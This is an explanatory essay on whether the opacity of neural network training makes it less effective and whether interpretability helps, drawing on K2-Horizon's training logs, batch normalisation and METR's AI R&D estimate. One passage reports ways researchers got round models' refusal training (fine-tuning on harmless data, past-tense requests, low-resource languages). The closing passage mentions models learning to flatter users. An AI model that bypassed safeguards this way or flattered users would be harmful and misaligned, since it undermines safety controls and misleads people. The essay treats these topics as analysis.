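# Does the opacity of neural network learning make training less effective, and can interpretability help?

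## What is hidden in neural network training, and what effective training means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An automatic procedure called training starts from random weights and changes them little by little as it works through examples, until the function gives useful outputs. Chatbots, image classifiers and translation systems are all made this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the examples, the layout of the network and the details of the procedure, and have to find out afterwards what the network has learned.

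Philosophers and engineers call this lack of understanding opacity. Interpretability research tries to reduce it by examining what happens inside a network, using tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to look for recognisable patterns in the network's activity. Whether opacity makes training less effective depends on what people fail to understand and what they want from training.

### How training works

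Most networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons. The input arrives as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the output to the next layer. These outputs are called activations. Once training ends, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each input.

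Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. This number is the loss. For a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small distance the other way:

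new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The symbol η (eta) stands for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight can illustrate a full training step. Suppose its output is wx, the input x is 2 and the correct answer is 6, so the ideal weight is 3. Training starts at w = 1. The network predicts 2, so the loss, defined as ½(wx − 6)², is ½(2 − 6)² = 8. The gradient is (wx − 6) × x = (−4) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04.

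The same example shows why the learning rate matters:

| Learning rate η | Weight after one step | Loss after one step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 7.37 | w creeps towards 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.88 | w closes in on 3 quickly |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | w jumps between 5 and 1 for ever |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 15.68 | the loss grows at every step |

The safe range can be calculated by hand for a single weight but not, in practice, for a large network, partly because the weights depend on one another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this as feedback in which each weight's step depends on the current values of all the others and changes the next gradient for every weight.

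So people find the learning rate largely by experiment. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people fix before training, like the number of layers, the number of examples per step and the method of drawing the initial random weights. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. The team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained six language models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. It tested many learning rates on small models, found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of model size, and used that pattern to choose a rate of 0.00014 for the largest. The largest model's main training stage took 450,000 steps, each computed from about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. About every 250 steps, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training could resume after a failure.

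Developers train language models in stages, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Post-training then turns this general text predictor into an assistant or an agent. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that post-training often uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Many developers now add a mid-training stage between the two, with more specialised data. For the K2 models, post-training included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a setting such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checker scores the result, and the update favours what succeeded. The data and the objective differ between stages,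 but every stage makes small changes to the weights in a direction that improves a number.

### What people do not know about a trained network

The training procedure itself is not mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program the gradient calculation themselves. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) even holds that nothing about the learning process is hidden. Yet someone who wrote every line of the training code may still be unable to answer three questions about the result.

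One is what the trained network computes. In the toy example, the final weight of 3 shows the rule, which is to multiply by three. A large network's weights are just as open to inspection, but a reader could not work out from a complete print-out of them how the network classifies a review as hostile or a proof as valid. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity.

Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for a separate problem, the difficulty of understanding why the procedure works. It covers questions such as why one run converges and another does not, or how fast the loss will fall. One example is the choice of initial weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to classify images when its initial weights came from one bell curve, but failed to learn when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. In another, the choice between two similar methods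 changed the error on new data by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl argue that even experts can seldom predict such effects roughly before training, and often have to guess a setting and then adjust it.

People may also be unable to say which data caused which behaviour. Every example changes all the weights at once, and the size of the change depends on what the network has already learned. Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in which a change to one training picture altered the network's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. The change was invisible, so nobody could have found the cause by looking at the training set.

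Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. Researchers might trace a model's knowledge of a fact to the documents it came from without knowing how the network stores it. They might also map the circuit, the set of connected parts that carries out a computation, without knowing why it formed during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most research on the mechanisms inside networks describes the computations a model performs but not why they developed.

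Company secrecy is a separate matter. Developers often decline to disclose what data or how much computing power they used, and they have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the worst-covered subjects. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the public documents for 41 language model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Releases that shared little beyond the weights met 5.2 criteria on average, and those that also shared substantial code and data met 16.1.

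A company can end secrecy by publishing its files, but this would not end opacity, which comes from the complexity of the computation and, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes, affects insiders and outsiders alike. For example, the K2 Team released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs for K2-Horizon, yet could offer only a hypothesis about why sudden jumps in the loss kept occurring late in training, when an earlier model had suffered nearly all of its jumps early on. The team suspects the learning rate, which it held at its peak throughout. Secrecy still affects opacity, because researchers outside a company cannot study a training process without seeing its records.

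### What counts as effective

In the plainest sense, effective training means reaching a given loss with little computing power, data and money. Hyperparameter choices directly affect how much is needed. When the K2 Team halved the number of tokens per step on three small test models, the final training loss was 2.7% to 5.1% lower for the same amount of data, so the team also halved the number it planned to use for its largest model. But the size of the gain depends on which text is used to measure the loss. On text the models had not trained on, the loss improved by 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and was slightly worse for the third.

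Reliability is separate from efficiency. A training run that looks efficient on paper may still break down partway or give a different result when repeated. In large language models, the usual symptom is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. Often the run recovers by itself or after a restart from the latest checkpoint. When that fails, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose more work. The K2 Team counted 40 such rollbacks in the pretraining of its largest model. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The system resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place on five of the six replays that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed more than forty times from a single checkpoint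 before another rollback got it through. Most of the team's smaller models had far less trouble, so reliability at one size is a poor guide to reliability at another.

Finally, effective training means that the model learns what its makers wanted. The loss measures only what someone has managed to specify, so a model can achieve a low loss and still perform badly by other measures. The two K2 models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights had extensive training on long tasks, which was meant to make them better agents. This training also made them prone to getting stuck in repetitive loops, and the team had to add a short corrective stage. During mid-training, the stage after pretraining, the smaller model lost about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, then regained them by the next evaluation. The loss showed no matching jump, so an engineer watching only the loss would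 have missed the drop.

These aims can conflict. In the toy example, a learning rate of 0.01 is very safe but slow, while 0.1 gets close to the answer in a few steps but leaves less margin before the jumps begin. So a claim that a method "improves training" is not very informative unless it specifies which of the aims the method serves and how it affects the others.

### Where understanding could make a difference

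Gradient descent can take a step without anyone understanding what the network is learning. The update rule uses only the old weights, the learning rate and the gradient, so a computer would move w from 1 to 1.8 whether or not anyone knew that the network was learning to multiply by three. The same is true of a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

If opacity impairs training, then, it must do so through people's choices about which data and settings to use, what objective to train on, and when to step in. *K2-Horizon* makes a similar distinction within a single run, separating automatic restarts from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the configuration, data or code. Even the automatic restarts depend on human judgement. The monitoring program triggered a rollback when the loss exceeded 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 on at least one of them. People chose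 those thresholds to suit that run, and would have to choose new ones if the usual range of the loss shifted. The team also let the program resume from the same checkpoint repeatedly, because repeated failure at one step is a sign that an engineer needs to decide how far back to go.

The claim that opacity makes training less effective is therefore counterfactual. It means that designers who understood more would have made different choices, and that those choices would have made training cheaper, more stable or closer to what they intended. The claim fails if better understanding would not have changed their choices, or if the different choices would not have improved training in any of these ways.

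The extra knowledge may come too late to act on. The K2 Team examined whether the size of the gradient predicts a loss spike and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before one, so late that the signal may be part of the spike. The knowledge may also take more work to obtain than it saves. Returning to step 196,000 meant repeating some 3,500 steps, under 1% of the model's pretraining. A perfect diagnosis of that spike would have saved only those steps, the failed replays and the engineers' time, unless it also prevented some of the other rollbacks.

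Knowledge may also be useful even when it falls well short of understanding. To choose its mixture of pretraining data, the K2 Team compared candidates on small models and fitted curves to predict how each would do at full size. The team predicted that the mixture that had done best in models with 1.5 billion weights would be the worst of three at 32 billion, about two points behind the best on an average of benchmark scores. It therefore changed its choice. The curves made the decision better informed, although the two-point gap is itself a prediction. They relied on a regularity in test scores, which the team could find without looking inside a network. If fitted curves can supply most of what designers need, opacity hinders them less than it appears to.

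Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They propose measuring progress towards a science of training by three abilities: predicting a property of a model before its run has finished, redirecting a run that is heading towards a bad result, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties one wants. Each would be useful in practice. A reliable prediction, for example, can spare a team a failed run. They add that none of these abilities proves understanding, because a team could predict by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good design by trying enough configurations.

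The best evidence on whether understanding would make training more effective would be a controlled comparison in which two groups train the same kind of network on the same budget, one with the help of a specific insight and the other by ordinary tuning. The first group's budget would have to include the work of finding the insight. The next best evidence is cases in which practitioners adopted a method that came out of theory, provided that trial and error would not soon have found it anyway. A failed run that nobody can explain is weak evidence, because understanding might not have prevented the failure. The success of models that nobody understands is equally weak evidence that opacity does no harm, because training might have gone better with understanding.

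For interpretability in particular, the evidence must also show that researchers can predict a new behaviour before it appears and act on the prediction. This is much harder than looking back over saved checkpoints to find an internal change that came before the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all demonstrations so far are retrospective. They say a complete intervention would involve monitoring some quantity during training, setting its acceptable range beforehand, intervening when it leaves that range, and checking afterwards that the remedy worked. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole sequence at scale.

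## The case that poor understanding makes training wasteful and unreliable

The complaint that people train networks without knowing why their methods work predates today's chatbots. In December 2017, while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemists had made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, much as machine learning researchers had built systems that could win at Go and recognise speech. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to discard two thousand years of alchemical theories during the Scientific Revolution. Rahimi did not want systems that affect healthcare and elections to rest on knowledge like the alchemists'.

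As a remedy, Rahimi asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems". Yann LeCun objected in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi's follow-up with Benjamin Recht, says that rigour means, above all, better experiments, so the field would not have to wait for theory. They objected to research that consists of "trying things until they work", and wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, which explain one puzzling effect at a time. They also said they meant "alchemy" as a name for a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

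They argue that training is wasteful partly because practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent, or a popular variant of it, can train it. The surviving designs therefore suit the existing procedure. If someone then invents a procedure that lowers the training error faster, it may do worse on new data, because nobody selected the networks to work with it. Engineers would like to improve the procedure and the network separately, but in deep learning that often fails.

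The other part concerns reliability, and here the evidence was uneven. The talk included a case in which a change to the way software rounded numbers had ruined a training run. A colleague later found the cause. The run used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by a running average, v, of that weight's squared gradients:

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

Adam's β₂ setting is normally 0.999. The average starts at zero and is too low at first, so at step t Adam divides it by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, which made both the average and its divisor zero, so the calculation failed. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug.

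They stood by two other cases, in which changing the order of a sum led gradient descent to very different weights. The order makes no difference on paper, but a computer rounds as it adds, so the last digits can change. They also defended an experiment in which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum on a two-layer network. A critic had suspected that the problem was unnaturally lopsided, with a condition number (the ratio between its most and least sensitive directions) of 10²⁰, but gradient descent also failed when the condition number was 10⁵.

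The bug makes this case a weaker example of training being deeply mysterious, but it also illustrates a practical problem. People without a firm expectation of how a run should behave will find it hard to tell a programming mistake from a fault in the method.

### Patching flaws after training

Rahimi worried about getting training to work. Biderman and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with what developers do when a trained model misbehaves. Developers usually train it a little more, or filter its inputs and outputs. Biderman and colleagues compare this to film-makers leaving a mistake on set for the editors to "fix in post". They propose instead treating a finished model as a snapshot of a process and asking what in that process produced the flaw. An explanation of the process has the practical advantage over a patch that it should apply to every model the process produces, not just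 one set of weights.

They give several examples of fixes that did not solve the underlying problem. Developers use post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests, but other researchers have got round those refusals by training the model further on harmless data, putting the request in the past tense, or translating it into a language with little text online. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts such as "CEO" mostly with pictures of white men, the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's associations did not change. After Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, Google tried for years to fix the software without success, and finally stopped it from recognising primates at all.

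Biderman and colleagues see a pattern here that other fields, including aviation, have outgrown. Early aircraft designers changed wing shapes by trial and error. The Wright brothers made progress by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiling tables of the results, and a full theory of flight came later. This history supports Rahimi's request for simple experiments more than a demand for theory, because the tables were useful before anyone could explain them.

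### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues would measure a science of training by how well it lets developers predict the results of training, intervene in a run, and design a training procedure to specification. These abilities get harder in that order, because a developer can hardly correct a run without some forecast of where it is heading. Developers can already forecast the loss quite well with scaling laws, which are curves relating loss to model size and computing power, but most other properties are much harder to forecast.

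One example is memorisation. Language models store some passages word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private. It is still an open question whether anyone can predict which passages a large model will memorise from a dataset in a fixed order without training the model. In earlier work, Biderman and others tried two methods that take less compute than training the large model in full. They made predictions from smaller, fully trained models and from the large model partway through training. The partly trained large model gave better predictions, but they were still not good enough, and this method takes more compute than the other because it requires part of the large training run.

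They also use memorisation as an example of where developers could intervene. If a model were starting to memorise private text, developers could change the remaining data before the memory became fixed. To do this well, they would need to know when a model is most likely to retain training text. One study found that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. Another found that memorisation rises sharply at the end of training, while memory of earlier passages fades unless they are repeated. With a theory that combined such effects, developers could work out when to introduce sensitive data, but no such theory exists yet.

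As an example of a design problem, Biderman and colleagues consider a company that wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as women hold that job in United States labour statistics. The company needs to know what share of the training pictures should show women for the generated pictures to match those statistics. Several studies have found that using the target share in the training data does not work, because models do not simply copy the rates in their data. Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does work.

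Suppose the target is 40% women, but a model trained on data with 40% women generates only 30%. The company could try 50% next, but it would have to train again to see the result. Trying out values on a small model may not help much, because f can change with size. In experiments on image classifiers, Hall and colleagues found in 2022 that the exaggeration of a bias was related to the model's capacity, and that it occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category. Each later stage of training could shift the rate again. A company that knew f could solve for p and train once, although a fitted curve might be enough for that. This is probably the clearest example of how poor understanding could make training both more expensive and less likely to hit its target.

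### Training without correction along the way

Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the company Goodfire, extends the argument from particular flaws to the whole way developers work. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, February 2026), he calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket". Developers guess at a setup, train, evaluate the result, adjust the setup and train again. At the end, they hope their evaluations have caught everything they care about.

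McGrath borrows control theory's distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems. An open-loop system follows its settings whatever happens, like a toaster that runs for two minutes even if the bread is burning. A closed-loop system measures the result and corrects itself, like a thermostat. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that closing the loop requires ways to both observe and control the process. He thinks interpretability can provide the observation by showing how an update would change the model before anyone applies it.

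Gradient descent measures the loss and corrects the weights at every step. This is feedback, so calling training open-loop is too strong if taken literally. Developers also test checkpoints during a run, which is how the K2 Team caught a drop in ability that the loss did not show. McGrath's point holds for properties that the loss does not measure and that nobody has thought to test.

Such properties matter because models learn more from data than developers intend. McGrath gives the example of arithmetic texts written in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate, because both changes lower the loss. Real datasets contain many accidental patterns of this kind, such as favourite phrases or concepts that happen to occur together. Developers try to dilute them with larger and more varied datasets, which costs money and works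 only for the patterns they have anticipated. The problem is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training and nobody can read through it beforehand.

McGrath also sees waste in how developers use human judgement. An expert who reviews an answer could explain at length what is wrong with it, but ordinary training reduces the review to a score or a preference between two answers. The model then needs many scored answers to learn what a sentence could have conveyed. The argument depends on someone finding a way to connect the expert's explanation to the right parts of the network.

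Goodfire has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need interpretability. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises a platform for examining and debugging models to companies that train them. A lot of money is at stake. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying the company. McGrath's argument could still be right, but Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

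In the Goodfire essay, McGrath concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem by ordinary means, such as generating arithmetic texts without the pirate voice. He also concedes that the meaning of a network's parts may drift during training, so a tool that reads them correctly at one point may misread them later. And he expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, once the network's internal structure has largely formed. This last point limits the lottery argument, because pretraining uses most of the computing power and his remedy would do little for it, at least at first.

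### The premises of the argument

Put together, these complaints form an argument with six premises, and all but the last are empirical.

| Premise | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can forecast few properties of a model other than its loss | Empirical | Good: memorisation and social bias are open problems, though forecasts of some test scores have succeeded |
| They therefore rely on trial and error, and discover many flaws late | Empirical | Good, though they also test models during training |
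| Trial and error wastes resources, and late repairs often fail | Empirical | Many examples of failed repairs, much less on the total cost |
| Researchers can find out things about training that would lead to better choices | Empirical | Partial, and stronger for some properties than for others |
| Those choices would save more than the research costs | Empirical | Weak |
| A flaw that a patch hides is still a failure of training | A judgement about aims | Depends on what the makers wanted |

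If all six claims are true, opacity makes training less effective. DALL-E 2 shows why the judgement about aims matters. Editing prompts was an easy way to get varied pictures, which was enough if the company wanted only that, but it left the bias in the model.

The failed repairs are the most vivid part of the case, but they can be given too much weight, because opacity is to blame for a brittle fix only if understanding would have led to a better one. A tester who noticed the gap with past-tense requests could have added past-tense examples to the training data without knowing why the gap existed, and a researcher who did know why might have had nothing better to suggest. Google Photos is a stronger example, because years of ordinary repairs had failed. Even there, Google may have decided that one more offensive label was too great a risk, in which case a better explanation of the error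 might not have changed its decision.

More useful evidence would come from cases where someone found the cause of a flaw and used that knowledge to make a repair that ordinary methods had missed. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data, described something close to this in September 2026. Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. To show that opacity had made training less effective, such a fix would also have to work better than what a competent team could do without the tracing.

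The saving also has to exceed the price of the research. Suppose a research project costs R and has a probability q of success, and that success would save a fraction s of the cost C of each of n training runs. On average the project pays for itself if

q × s × n × C > R

If, for illustration, a project has a 50% chance of cutting the cost of ten $50 million training runs by 2%, it is worth up to $5 million. The argument therefore appeals to people who think about the largest models, where even a small saving is a lot of money. The calculation leaves out the harm that a badly trained model does after release, which could matter more than the training bill. But the number of runs, n, should include only those to which the finding applies, and there may be few of them. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the broad mechanisms inside language models stayed the same across sizes and checkpoints,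 and other work in which even these varied between networks.

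## The case that training succeeds without understanding

If a finding about one network may not carry over to the next, a developer might do better to spend money on another experiment or a longer training run than on interpretability. People who take this view can accept that networks are opaque. They argue that training keeps improving anyway, and that engineers have usually started by improving methods they didn't yet understand.

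### Machines before theories

The day after Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, responded by pointing to inventions that came before the theory explaining them, such as the steam engine, which engineers built long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. According to Synced, he also thought that attitudes like Rahimi's were the main reason researchers had ignored the effectiveness of neural networks in the 1980s. If he was right, waiting for a theory before trusting a method can set a field back by years, and critics who call machine learning alchemy should take that delay into account.

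LeCun still called understanding "a good thing". His claim was about when theory is developed, and it leaves open how much theory helps after that. It helped a good deal with engines. Rudolf Diesel started from thermodynamics when he set out to design a more efficient one. Biderman and colleagues point to a less encouraging precedent in medicine before germ theory, when doctors refined their treatments without knowing what caused disease.

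LeCun also doubted that the simple theorems Rahimi wanted exist, at least for neural networks. He compared the problem to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and to the three-body problem, which concerns how three objects move under one another's gravity. There is no general formula for the motion in either case.

The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Physicists know the laws in both cases, and an engineer can simulate the air flowing over a wing far more cheaply than building the aircraft. People know the update rule for a neural network equally well, but the only way to simulate a training run exactly is to do it. Developers lack a shortcut that takes much less compute than the run itself. Such a shortcut need not be a simple theorem. Biderman and colleagues expect theories of AI to be approximate and limited to particular areas, and note that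 thermodynamics and genetics made progress by treating very random processes statistically.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, makes a broader argument against relying on human insight. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

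Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off. Methods that can use more computation keep improving as computers get cheaper.

The methods that lost in these contests relied on knowledge of chess, Go or speech, whereas a theory of training is knowledge about the general method. For instance, a rule for lowering the learning rate as models grow contains no facts about language, but it helps developers use more computation. Following Sutton's advice to prefer methods that scale even requires some knowledge of this kind, since someone has to work out which methods scale.

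Sutton's essay bears more directly on how researchers spend their time. He writes that the two approaches need not conflict, but that in practice "time spent on one is time not spent on the other". The same applies to a researcher who could either map a circuit or help run a larger experiment. Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He is warning designers against building such simplifications into a system, but his warning may also be relevant to interpretability researchers who hope to find tidy human concepts inside a network.

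However, Sutton's lesson is about what happens as computation becomes much cheaper over the years. A team with a fixed budget for this month's run cannot wait for that, and Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term.

### Batch normalisation, a success with a doubtful explanation

Batch normalisation comes close to an example that would support LeCun's argument, a technique that made training much more effective while its users were wrong about why it worked. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015), and builders of image networks soon adopted it almost everywhere.

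A batch is the group of examples that the network processes in one training step. For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the values that the neuron produced across the batch and rescales them:

normalised value = (value − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The network then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so it can use a different scale if that lowers the loss. Suppose a neuron produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubled all four values, the normalised values would stay the same.

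Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalisation to keep each layer's inputs stable during training. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers before it, and those outputs change as the earlier layers train. They called this "internal covariate shift" and thought it slowed training because each layer had to keep adapting to new inputs. Normalisation alone more than halved the number of steps an image classifier needed to reach the accuracy it had reached without it. Together with a learning rate five times higher and several other adjustments, it cut the number by a factor of 14.

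Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with and without batch normalisation. In a third version, they added random noise to the values straight after normalising them. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, which put back the instability that batch normalisation was supposed to remove.

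The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised network and much better than the network without normalisation, although its layers received less stable inputs than either. This is evidence that stable inputs were not what made training faster. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues then measured the shift in another way. They calculated the gradient for one layer, updated the layers before it, and calculated the gradient again. A large difference between the two gradients means updating the earlier layers disturbed the later layer's learning. The difference was often as large with batch normalisation as without it, and sometimes larger.

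They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. When they moved the weights by various distances along the gradient, the loss and the gradient both changed less in the normalised network. If the gradient changes slowly, it stays accurate over a longer step, which would explain why batch normalisation allows higher learning rates. Other ways of rescaling the values, which do not stabilise the inputs in the same sense, gave similar improvements.

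This is good evidence for part of LeCun's position. Developers had three years of faster training from a technique whose explanation then failed its first direct test, and the better explanation did not make the technique obsolete. But Ioffe and Szegedy designed the technique to fix what they thought was slowing training down. Their hypothesis was apparently wrong, yet it led them to a useful design, so the case offers little support for doing without hypotheses altogether.

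It is harder to say how much the mistake slowed research. During those three years, other researchers may have spent time trying to reduce internal covariate shift when they could have studied smoothness, but there is no way to check. The test was easy to run, since it needed only small networks and some added noise. Rahimi had used batch normalisation in his talk as an example of a technique that the field could not properly explain, and he was asking for simple experiments like this one.

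### Leaving the search to machines

Sutton wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". Developers can apply that idea to training itself. A program proposes a change to the training procedure, tries it on a small model, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats, without anyone needing to know why a change helped.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google used a program to search for better training algorithms. It started from a version of Adam, the common variant of gradient descent, and randomly altered its code. This produced a method called Lion, which uses only the direction in which each weight should move and moves every weight by the same amount. In some image experiments, Lion reached the same accuracy with up to five times less pretraining computation. On language modelling it did about as well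 as Adam or better. Methods that won on small tasks often lost their advantage on larger ones, so the researchers retested the candidates at greater scale. They also simplified the winning program themselves.

AI systems that write code and run experiments can now search far more widely, and companies use them throughout their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed public evidence of how much this helps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

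METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

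METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the speed-up, though Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

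The 80% figure has already drawn an objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments as well. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra experiments are counted separately.

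Google DeepMind, which also uses AI heavily in its research, had reached a different result a month earlier. As part of a broad assessment of the risks of using AI in machine learning research, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

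Both results may be right. They concern different companies, and METR worked from the abilities of finished models, while Google's finding covers the whole research process. Google was also assessing itself, and its position may be changing. In an interview published in late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in AI's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

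### What fast progress leaves open

If METR's central estimate is correct and AI caused most of the acceleration, that would be strong evidence that developers can make large gains without first understanding what their networks learn. It would not show how much more they could have gained with that understanding. A company that doubled its pace might have tripled it with a better theory of training, or the theory might have made no difference, and the index would be the same in both cases.

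It is also unclear how much of this progress came without understanding. An AI system can search blindly for a better setting, but it can also run a controlled experiment to explain a failure. METR's estimate covers AI assistance of every kind, and its published figures do not separate these two uses. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants expected automated research to weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

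The measurements also cover only part of what makes training effective. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. A model can improve on these while picking up habits its makers did not want. The index also provides little evidence about how often training runs fail.

Biderman and colleagues call the view that experiments, benchmarks and later repairs are enough "engineering sufficiency". They accept that these methods work but object that the methods improve a model "locally and opaquely", so developers cannot foresee failures, repairs do not reliably carry over to new cases, and success at one model size is a limited guide to the next.

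The point about size is the strongest. A search needs many trials, which are too expensive to run on the largest models, so developers have to search on small models and hope that the results transfer. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with Lion. The K2 Team faced a similar problem when choosing training data, and dealt with it by fitting curves across several model sizes, without explaining why the ranking changed with model size. So the objection shows that developers need some way to predict what happens at larger scale, but not that they need to explain it.

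Biderman and colleagues are equally critical of automated research. They argue that if the research process itself becomes a black box, people will produce models faster without understanding their failures, and will gain neither predictive theories nor principled control. They give too little evidence for the claim about control. An automated search might find a procedure that reliably produces a desired property, and a company that tested the procedure thoroughly could use it without a theory of why it works.

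Their worry is much more convincing for properties that nobody has thought to measure, where McGrath's complaint about ordinary training also applies to automated search. If a change to the training data improves the benchmarks but also makes the model more likely to flatter its users, the search will keep the change unless its score penalizes flattery. Searching harder does not fix this, and may turn up more such changes. Somebody has to notice the side effect, and better tools for seeing what a model has learned could help.

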